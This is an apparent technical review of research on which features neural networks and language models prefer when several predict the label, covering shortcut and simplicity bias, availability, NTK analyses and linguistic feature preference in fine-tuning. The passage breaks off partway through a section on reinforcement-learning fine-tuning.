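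The 256 training examples were enough to identify the XOR feature. It depends on two of 16 bits, so there are 120 possible pairs. The XOR of the right pair would match about 230 of the labels, while the XOR of any other pair would match about 128. A program that checked every pair would easily find the right one, but gradient descent doesn't check every pair.

In this experiment, decoding and behaviour mostly agreed about XOR. Probes on the last hidden layer could decode it reliably only when the behavioural test showed that the network was using it, and nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did only slightly better. The linear feature was fairly easy to decode even when it predicted nothing, so its decodability was a poor guide to whether the network used it. When the feature in either half was useless, probes could still decode individual bits from that half with about 80 per cent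 accuracy. The suppressed XOR feature was hard to recover because the network no longer had the combination of bits in an accessible form.

As with the pictures, the network preferred the feature that was easier to decode before training. Decoding accuracy was about 75 per cent for the linear feature and 50 per cent, or chance, for XOR. The order of learning was also similar. With the linear feature at only 0.65, the network learned it first, then came to rely on XOR and used the linear feature less, though still above chance.

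### Does more data change the preference?

The network might have failed to learn XOR because it had only 256 training examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) controlled for this. One feature in its dataset was linear and predicted the label with 95 per cent accuracy. The others predicted it perfectly but placed the two classes in seven alternating bands along a line, so a network had to find six boundaries to separate them. The training set was large enough for networks to reach 100 per cent test accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

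When the linear feature was present, the networks reached only about 95 per cent accuracy. Shuffling that feature reduced accuracy to chance (50 per cent), while shuffling all the banded features made no difference. The networks had therefore relied exclusively on the linear feature, even though it was the worst predictor. Their training accuracy was 98 to nearly 100 per cent, so they had also fitted most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, presumably by memorising them, without learning the bands.

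Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks classified the images by the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

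But more data can reverse a preference. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) extended the XOR idea to parity features, which indicate whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The subset includes about half the bits, so a feature with more bits is harder to learn. One experiment paired an eight-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 with a second feature, and varied the second feature's size from six to 12 bits and its predictivity from 0.5 to 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a standard feedforward network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to use the more predictive feature in every case.

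This result seems to conflict with that of Shah and colleagues, but both features in Paren's experiment required a nonlinear computation, so neither had the advantage of a linear feature. Paren also found cases in which networks still favored easier features. When five easy features with predictivities of 0.6 accompanied one perfect feature, networks trained on 8,000 examples struggled to use the perfect feature if it had ten or more bits. When the easy features had only two bits, the difficulty began once the perfect feature had 14 bits.

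Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, varied the size of the training set in a more visual task. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was more predictive. Networks trained on small sets relied on colour, and those trained on larger sets relied increasingly on shape. In a second version, a watermark along the edge of the image predicted the label better than the digit did, but using it required learning many arbitrary patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the digit, and those trained on still more used the watermark. More data therefore favoured the more predictive feature, even when a person would not want the network to use it.

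Shah and colleagues' networks did not use better features even when they had enough data to learn them, so no single amount of data is always enough to make networks prefer better features over easy ones. A preference score describes a network trained on a particular dataset, so it is risky to quote the score without the dataset's size.

### Giving several cues an equal chance

An experiment with two features shows which one a network prefers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca et al., 2021) introduces a test called WCST-ML, designed to rank more than two. It is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number.

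Suppose there are three colours, three shapes, three sizes and three orientations, each numbered 1 to 3, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The training set contains only the three in which all the numbers match, such as colour 1 with shape 1, size 1 and orientation 1. Any one of the four cues therefore predicts the label perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues call this the diagonal dataset because the training examples would lie on the diagonal of a table of colours against shapes.

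After training, the researchers tested the network on combinations outside the diagonal and scored its answers once for each cue, treating that cue as the correct label. If the test gives every combination equal weight, a network that always follows colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each of the other cues, because each of those cues agrees with colour a third of the time.

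Scimeca and colleagues applied this to dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes that they also rendered in three other colours. They trained a feedforward network, a 20-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random weights. Colour scored near 100 per cent for all three architectures. The other cues stayed at 33.3 per cent for the feedforward network and the transformer, while the convolutional network made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the predictive cues, size ranked first and the order of the rest didn't change, so the preference for some cues over others wasn't limited to colour.

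Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. No cue dominated as much as colour had, but all three architectures preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. If a hiring dataset linked all three to the outcome, a network trained on it might pick up ethnicity most readily. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, so the researchers suspected that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue.

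### Do networks prefer colour as such?

Networks preferred colour to shape in both WCST-ML and Hermann and Lampinen's images. Wolff and Wolff (2022) argue in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* that the type of feature doesn't affect this preference once other differences are controlled for.

Wolff and Wolff began with ten small objects, consisting of three shapes, three textured patches and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of objects on a black background, such as a plus sign with a textured patch. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine datasets of five classes, with each object appearing once per dataset. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on one dataset and then tested it on all 45 pairs. If the plus sign belonged to class 1 and the blue circle to class 2, the network's prediction for an image containing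 both showed which object it relied on. An object's preference score was the share of test images containing it that the network assigned to its class.

The number of pixels in an object strongly predicted its preference score. Wolff and Wolff made one shape, one colour and one texture large, and another of each small. The large objects were the most preferred and the small ones the least. When the researchers swapped the sizes, the preferences swapped too. Among objects with similar numbers of pixels, they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

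Wolff and Wolff then held the pixel counts fixed and changed the blue circle. Its score fell steadily as they varied its hue more from image to image, moved its colour towards the green circle's, or removed it from more of its class's training images. They summarise the results as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal and variation, overlap and poor predictivity as the noise. This is a useful list of influences, but it isn't yet a formula, because the terms have no common unit or weights.

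An experiment in Wolff and Wolff's appendix shows that how much a feature varies within a class can matter more than how many pixels it covers. They trained a network on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position depended on the class, so both the digit and the pixel predicted the label. The network could hardly classify digits once the pixel was removed. In the earlier study that they were reproducing, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 13. The network apparently relied on the pixel because it was always in exactly the same place for its class. When they trained on digits that closely resembled the average for their class, the network learned to use the digits and became insensitive to the pixel. At intermediate levels of variety, it was accurate when it had both cues but could not classify well from either one alone. Such a network has a preference score near zero even though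 it uses both.

The two cues in Wolnitza and Dellen's images, symbols and a pattern, had equal numbers of pixels, but the network still ignored one of them. The symbols could appear anywhere in the image and the network had to count how many there were of each kind, whereas the pattern showed up as more pixels in one region than another.

Wolff and Wolff's claim that feature types are equivalent is compatible with the colour preference in the other studies. They used separate objects for "colour" and "shape", so they could enlarge each independently. In Trifeature and dSprites, colour and shape are properties of the same object, and colour is the more available of the two. The same pixels show both, so we can't equalise their pixel counts. It's reasonable to expect networks to favour colour over shape in pictures like these, but not to assume they would still do so however the images were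 changed.

### From generated data to photographs

The studies agree that networks often rely much more on one useful feature than another, and that how easily a feature can be extracted can matter more than how well it predicts the label. They show less about how strong these preferences are in ordinary datasets, because most use features that researchers can vary independently and set to exact levels of predictivity. In photographs, an animal's outline, coat and surroundings all vary in degree and affect one another, and many such features are only partly predictive. Marty and colleagues note that a network may blend these features instead of switching between them, in which case it may have no single dominant feature. The unlabelled cue in the face experiment adds a practical difficulty, because researchers can balance or shuffle only the features they have thought of.

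Tests on photographs also need carefully designed images. In a well-known test, researchers give an object the texture of a different object and see which of the two an ImageNet network names. Wolff and Wolff noticed that the texture covered the whole image, including the background. On the original images, a trained ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4 per cent of the cases where it followed either cue. When they blanked out the background, the same network followed shape in 66.3 per cent of such cases. Even a well-balanced conflict test measures which cue the network follows when the two disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* points out that it doesn't measure how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture usually belong to the same object.

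## Why are some features preferred over others?

In most of the experiments so far, networks favoured the feature that seemed easier to extract. That explains little if the preference is the only evidence that the feature was easier. To explain the preference, researchers need to set or measure each feature's availability (how easy it is to extract) before seeing which one the network uses, and to show how being easier to extract gives a feature an advantage during training.

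### Setting availability by hand

Hermann and colleagues built datasets from two hidden numbers, a shortcut value *z*₁ and a core value *z*₂. Each example has a class, *y* = 1 or *y* = −1. The two numbers come from normal distributions with variance 1, centred on *yμ*₁ and *yμ*₂, so the sign of each number tends to match *y*. Moving the centres further from zero makes a feature more predictive. Setting *μ* = 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and *μ* = 1.28 gives 0.9.

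The network doesn't receive these two numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions of length 1. The multipliers *a*₁ and *a*₂ set the availability of each feature. Doubling *a*₁ doubles the shortcut's contribution to the input but doesn't change how often its sign matches the class, so the researchers can vary availability and predictivity separately. They also made some features less available by passing them through a random nonlinear network first, which makes them harder to recover.

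Because the shortcut carries information about the class, a good classifier should use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier, which linear discriminant analysis can find for these data. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the core and shortcut values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best classifier gives the core value about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut value.

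To test a classifier, they give it 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two values and count how closely its answers follow the sign of each:

reliance = agreement with the shortcut − agreement with the core feature

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Each agreement runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for a perfect match. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the data justify.

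When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, an eight-layer network preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even if the core feature was more predictive. The bias grew with depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

Linear models do well here because they can cancel the amplification. If the shortcut's contribution is 64 times as large, a weight 1/64 as large offsets it. The two hidden values contain partly different noise, so only one balance between them fits the data best, and training moves towards it regardless of the amplification.

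This argument fails if the two features agree on every training example, because many balances then fit equally well. Suppose both values are 1 or −1 and always match in training. Gradient descent on a single linear layer, starting from zero weights, arrives at

output = (*a*₁²*z*₁ + *a*₂²*z*₂) / (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)

If the shortcut is amplified twice as much as the other feature, it counts four times as much when the two later disagree. So even a linear model can prefer the more available feature when the training data don't separate it from the alternative.

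Hermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values. They varied availability by changing the circle's size, as Wolff and Wolff had done with their objects. ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle was less predictive.

They also tested natural images. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and the researchers varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than the best classifier's would have. A network trained to predict whether a face was labeled "attractive" was similarly oversensitive to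 smiling.

They concluded by elimination that the background was more available than the bird. They then tested this by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey, and each change made the network rely more on the bird. These tests are better evidence than the elimination argument, but less clean than the experiments on generated data. Removing most of a lake also removes evidence that it is a lake, so such changes may make the background less informative as well as harder for a network to use.

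### How learning one example affects the others

When a training step improves the answer to one picture, it usually changes the answers to other pictures too. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures this effect. If *g*(*x*) is the list of gradients of the network's output for input *x*, with one entry per weight, then

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′)

A large positive value means that a step which raises the output for one input also raises it for the other.

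For a training set of *n* examples, the kernel is an *n* × *n* table. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples, such as "high for water backgrounds and low for land", and each has an eigenvalue *λ*. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. With a squared-error loss, the network then learns each pattern independently:

error left in pattern *i* at time *t* = initial error × e^(−*ηλᵢt*)

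where *η* is the learning rate. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, then by the time the error in the first has fallen to 5 per cent of its initial value, 74 per cent of the error in the second remains. Eigenfunctions extend the same idea from a finite training set to a whole distribution of inputs. A network learns a feature early if the feature's values line up with the leading eigenfunctions, meaning those with the largest eigenvalues.

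Amplifying a feature can make a model learn it faster. For a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs, so tripling a feature's contribution to the inputs multiplies its contribution to the kernel by nine. If the features vary independently, the model learns the amplified one nine times as fast.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study which feature a two-layer network is more sensitive to. In linear networks, they found no difference at any amplification. Networks with ReLU units, which compute max(0, *z*), are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. Such a network therefore becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.8 (*μ* = 0.84) than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut is about 1.5 times as amplified.

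The proof assumes an extremely wide network and very little spread within each class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. The result therefore supports the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption of little spread. They analyse linear networks trained on clusters of examples, where a large cluster might contain waterbirds on water and a small one waterbirds on land. In their model, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the size of the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* is

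*wₖ* = *πₖmₖ* / (*v* + *πₖmₖ*²)

where *πₖ* is the cluster's share of the data, *mₖ* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose one cluster contains 45 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and both centres are at distance 1. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has about six and a half times the influence. As the variance approaches zero, both weights approach 1, so the clusters' influence becomes equal.

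This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers use different baselines. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the best linear fit to the training distribution. A network with these weights relies heavily on the shortcut because the shortcut is usually right in training. It can therefore fail badly on unusual examples without having a shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' sense, since it uses the shortcut no more than the best linear fit would.

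Lim and colleagues also propose measures for real datasets. For a feature whose values *g* are 1 or −1, what they call predictability is the average of *g* times the true label. This equals 2 × predictivity − 1, so a feature that matches 95 per cent of the labels scores 0.9. Their measure of availability is

availability = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

which is high when the feature lines up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. They calculated it for a pretrained ResNet-18 using 500 training images at a time. On both Waterbirds and the face dataset, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, despite being less predictive.

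However, the researchers had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because they chose labels the network was already known to favour. A test on handwritten digits avoids this problem. The researchers put a square patch in the corner of most images of one class and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The patch's measured availability rose with its size.

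### Learning in stages

The kernel theory assumes the kernel is fixed, but in ordinary networks, learning in one layer changes how fast the next layer learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the consequences for a linear network with two layers of weights.

They break the relation between inputs and outputs into separate modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, with a strength *s*. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the modes don't interact at the start. Each mode then has one weight *a* into the hidden layer and one weight *b* out of it. The product *u* = *ab* is the strength the network has learned so far, and training moves it towards *s*:

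*τ* d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

*τ* d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where *τ* is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight's growth depends on the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*) = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Integrating from an initial strength *u*₀ gives the time needed to reach any strength *u*:

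*t* = (*τ*/2*s*) · ln[*u*(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*))]

At half strength, *u* and *s* − *u* are equal and cancel, which leaves

half-strength time = (*τ*/2*s*) · ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀)

With *u*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half strength at about 1.9*τ* and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.5*τ*. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 4 per cent of its final strength. Under the same assumptions, a network with a single layer of weights does not learn modes in stages. Its equation is *τ* d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*, so every mode that starts from zero reaches half strength at about 0.7*τ*.

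Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a network with nonlinear tanh units, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task. They also assume that all inputs have equal variance, which removes any differences in amplification, so *s* is closer to predictivity than to availability. The derivation explains why a network learns strong relations before weak ones, but not why it would prefer a less predictive feature.

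A network also does not necessarily end up relying on the feature it learns first. A linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns every mode. If it has fewer hidden units than modes, it learns only the strongest ones, so its early preference for them lasts.

### When a shortcut holds back a better feature

A feature learned early can also slow the learning of later ones by reducing the errors that would drive their learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this happens in a version of the problem where a linear feature competes with XOR.

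Their inputs are lists of *d* values, each 1 or −1. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, which is the XOR of the first two values. The third value is a linear shortcut that matches the label with probability 1 − *λ*. Here *λ* is the share of exceptions, not an eigenvalue as before. The other values are random. The network has one hidden layer of *p* ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at each step.

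The theorem holds as *d* grows, for a large enough constant *C*, under these conditions ("≪" means "much smaller than"):

- Exceptions to the shortcut: *λ* ≪ 1/log *d*
- Learning rate: log(*d*)/*d*^*C* ≪ *η* ≪ 1/log³ *d*
- Hidden units: log⁵ *d* ≪ *p* ≪ *d*^*C*
- Scale of the initial weights: *d*^(−*C*/2) ≪ *θ* ≪ 1/log^(5*C*) *d*
- Batch size: *m* ≫ *d* log⁶(*d*)/*θ*²

With probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*), the trained network then almost always gives the same answer as the shortcut. Its accuracy is at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*) when the shortcut is right and at most *d*^(−*C*) when the shortcut is wrong. Training lasts about log(*d*)/*η* steps, or fewer by a factor of log log *d* if the initial weights are at the larger end of the range. Without the shortcut, the network can learn XOR in about log(*d*)/*η* steps.

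The proof follows the weights through training. At first, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a head start because the third value correlates with the label on its own, whereas neither of the first two does. Once the network answers most examples correctly using the shortcut, those examples produce very small gradients, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. The network could still learn XOR from the examples where the shortcut fails, but they are too rare.

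The condition on *λ* is what makes them too rare, and it is a strong one, because the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the shortcut's weights eventually stop growing. Their growth is proportional to

1 − *λ* − (the network's confidence in the shortcut)

so they start to shrink once the network trusts the shortcut more than its accuracy warrants. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 input values, networks did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some hidden units computed XOR while others kept the shortcut.

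A simplified analysis of a single unit gives the growth rate of the XOR weights as 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), where *λ* is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate falls from about 0.40 when 10 per cent of examples are exceptions to 0.09 when 1 per cent are. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the proof for a full network open. Their theorem therefore covers only a nearly perfect shortcut and a training run of limited length, and doesn't show that a network trained for longer would never learn XOR.

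### Is a simple feature the same as an available one?

Researchers often attribute these preferences to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. It is often useful. Paren's networks learned a 16-bit parity rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and applied it correctly to the rest. They could have fitted the training data equally well by memorising it.

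Shah and colleagues pointed out that simplicity bias can cause harm when the simplest feature is not the best one. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature, so their linear feature is simpler than their banded ones. In one experiment, a network was given one linear feature and 249 five-band features, all perfectly predictive, and it relied only on the linear one.

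They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature, a three-band feature and many noise values. With *d* input values, the weights on the linear feature end up roughly √*d* times as large as those on the banded one.

Counting pieces works for features like these, but it is hard to apply to photographs, and Paren notes that there is no consensus on what "simple" means. Other researchers define simple features as those that vary slowly across the input, that smaller networks can learn, or that have short descriptions. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest defining them as the features that are easiest to decode before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most cases, but some of the experiments separate them:

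| Pair of features | Simpler by number of pieces | Easier to decode before training | Preferred at equal predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and XOR | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Colour and shape in pictures | Hard to count | Colour | Colour |
| Amplified and unamplified linear features | Neither | Neither, for an unrestricted linear probe on the input | Amplified |

The last pair of features comes from Hermann and colleagues' generated data. One straight boundary is enough to separate the classes for each feature, and with enough examples a linear probe can recover both features exactly from the input. Networks still prefer the amplified one. The amplified feature would be easier to decode with a probe that penalizes large weights, so whether decodability matches availability depends partly on the probe.

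Availability also depends on the network and the training procedure. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, Paren's feedforward network reliably learned parity features of up to 22 bits. The transformer failed to learn an 18-bit feature, scoring only 50.6 per cent even on its training data. With ten times as many steps, it learned the feature perfectly. The feature had the same number of bits throughout, so its complexity alone can't explain the difference.

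"Available" is therefore the broadest of the three terms. A feature can be available because it is simple, large, or suited to the network. Researchers can predict availability from a feature's decodability before training, which they can measure before they know which feature the network will prefer.

Marty and colleagues make a more precise prediction by treating learning as compression. A network that uses a particular feature has a total cost of

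bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

where the extra bits come from the labels that the rule predicts badly. Suppose a shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.3 bits per example. The shape rule becomes cheaper after 3,000 / 0.3 = 10,000 examples, so a network should switch from colour to shape at about that point.

They estimate the length of each rule with an online code like Voita and Titov's, applied to a network trained on data in which only one feature is informative. A rule that takes fewer examples to learn counts as simpler, so this definition makes simplicity nearly the same as availability. The prediction still isn't circular, because they measure each feature separately before predicting what happens when a network has both. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at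 0.976.

Researchers disagree about how extreme simplicity bias is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines Shah and colleagues' images of digits joined to photographs, where shuffling the photographs had no effect on the network's answers. Its spectral analysis treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and the paper reports that these components do respond to the photographs.

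*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in their training data, rather than simple patterns as such, and that simple patterns happen to be common in the world. It cites evidence that, early in training, language models' predictions follow overall word frequencies and the models develop a component for predicting each word from the previous one. These patterns are both simple and very common in text, so their early appearance is compatible with either explanation.

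## How are feature preferences measured in language models?

The features of a text include the language it is in, whether it contains a certain word and whether its claims are true. Researchers can make two of these features agree in training and disagree in testing, as they do with red triangles. But a language model has usually trained on a lot of text before it trains on the ambiguous examples. In this earlier stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming words, which requires no labels. Fine-tuning then continues its training on a smaller set of examples of a specific task. Which feature the model learns to use in fine-tuning therefore depends partly on which features pretraining has already made easy to use.

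### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked how much pretraining a model needs before it prefers grammatical features to superficial ones. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. All these models are very small by current standards.

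Their 20 fine-tuning tasks pair each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. For example, one task pairs a linguistic feature, whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, whether the sentence contains "the". Every training sentence labelled 1 has both features, and every training sentence labelled 0 has neither. Each test sentence has exactly one of them, so the model's answer shows which feature it followed. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

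The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature on these test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. When the two classes are equally common and the model is equally accurate on both, the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a model that follows the linguistic feature 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5.

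A low score would mean little if the model couldn't detect the linguistic feature at all, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Most scores were near the maximum, except on two of the linguistic features, where models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. The researchers left out the cases where a model failed.

When both features predicted the label, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base regularly preferred the linguistic feature, and it still often followed the surface feature. To test how strong these preferences were, the researchers replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature matched the label.

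| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already winning some of the time at 0% |

In one task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, ten such sentences out of 10,000 were enough for RoBERTa-base. Preferences depended heavily on the surface feature. Models usually preferred capitalisation to the linguistic features, but most preferred the linguistic features to sentence length, even when nothing in the training data favoured the linguistic ones.

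Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, probed the same models for properties such as part of speech and sentence structure. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90 per cent of the possible improvement in the probes' scores. Description length, which also counts the effort a probe needs, showed most of its improvement by 100 million words. The preference for linguistic features appeared only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining first teaches a model to represent features and only much later which ones matter. I see no reason in these results to doubt that order, but the size of the gap is rough because the probes and the fine-tuning tasks tested different sets of features.

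However, more text doesn't reliably produce a preference for linguistic features. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, gives scores on six of the 20 tasks. Llama 2, which had far more pretraining than any RoBERTa model, averaged −0.24, and RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37. ELC-BERT, an entry with a modified architecture and a limit of 100 million words, averaged 0.10. Scores also varied widely between tasks. Llama 2 scored 0.93 on one and −0.96 on another. RoBERTa-base scored −0.95 on the task that paired "-ing" with "the", although Warstadt and colleagues had found that it usually preferred linguistic features to the presence of "the". A single score for a model's "linguistic bias" therefore depends heavily on which pairs of features are tested, and perhaps on the details of fine-tuning.

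### Predicting the choice before fine-tuning

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to explain why probes find rich grammatical information in models that don't use it. They started with BERT fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another. It predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes on BERT can recover who did what to whom with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

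Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. They call the feature that determines the label the target, *t*, and the feature that merely accompanies it the spurious feature, *s*. The first quantity is extractability, which they measure by description length:

relative extractability of the target = description length of *s* / description length of *t*

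A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The second quantity is evidence, the share of fine-tuning examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target. These examples show the model that the spurious feature alone doesn't determine the label.

They first tested this on a small network that classified lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally extractable, and the network learned to use the target perfectly once 0.1 per cent of the examples gave evidence against the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's description length was about a thousand times the spurious feature's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples gave evidence against the spurious feature.

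For language models, the researchers built 20 pairs of features from three rules of English grammar. For instance, "ever" is acceptable in "No student who was wrong ever resigned" but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The spurious feature was the presence of a negative word, which both sentences contain. The target feature was whether that word applies to the part of the sentence containing "ever", as it does only in the first. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest amount of evidence with which a model performed almost perfectly. Models tended to need less evidence when the target was more extractable, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models could use it without any evidence.

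For pretrained models, extractability has the same role as availability in Hermann and colleagues' account. It may also explain why Warstadt and colleagues' models needed fewer disambiguating sentences after more pretraining. But Zhang and colleagues found that description lengths had mostly stopped improving by 100 million words of pretraining, so extractability may not account for the whole change in preference. Lovering and colleagues also point out that a correlation doesn't show that making a feature more extractable would cause a model to use it.

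*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) extends the correlation to facts that models learned from real text. Mehri and Schütze took relations such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. For example, "crab" might stand for Europe. They would then fine-tune a model to answer "crab" for Paris and test it on Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The model could fit its training examples by memorising a label for each place or by using the continent, but only using the continent would give the right label for Munich.

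Across 11 language models and 70 relations, every model learned its fine-tuning examples perfectly. The models did better on new subjects when a linear probe could more accurately read the original answers from their activations before fine-tuning. The correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. Recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. After controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often those subjects occur in text, the correlation with the probe's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82. A model can therefore recall a fact, such as that Munich is in Europe, without using it to learn something new.

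*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides causal evidence that a suitable representation can improve generalisation, in one synthetic task about cities with known coordinates. Adding a vector containing each city's true position to the model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the generalisation score after fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.90. When each city was instead given a consistent but wrong position, the model still fitted the fine-tuning task but its generalisation score stayed at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the correct geometry and not just on having a distinct vector for each city. The experiment didn't test which of two equally predictive features the model prefers to learn.

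### When the training signal is a reward

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a response and receives a score for it rather than being shown a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability and evidence still predict which feature a model relies on after this kind of training.

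The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The model received a high reward for writing positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. A second model scored how positive the text was. The rating was the target feature, and the word "review" before it was the spurious feature. During training, "review" appeared with every high rating, and the researchers varied how often it also appeared with low ones.

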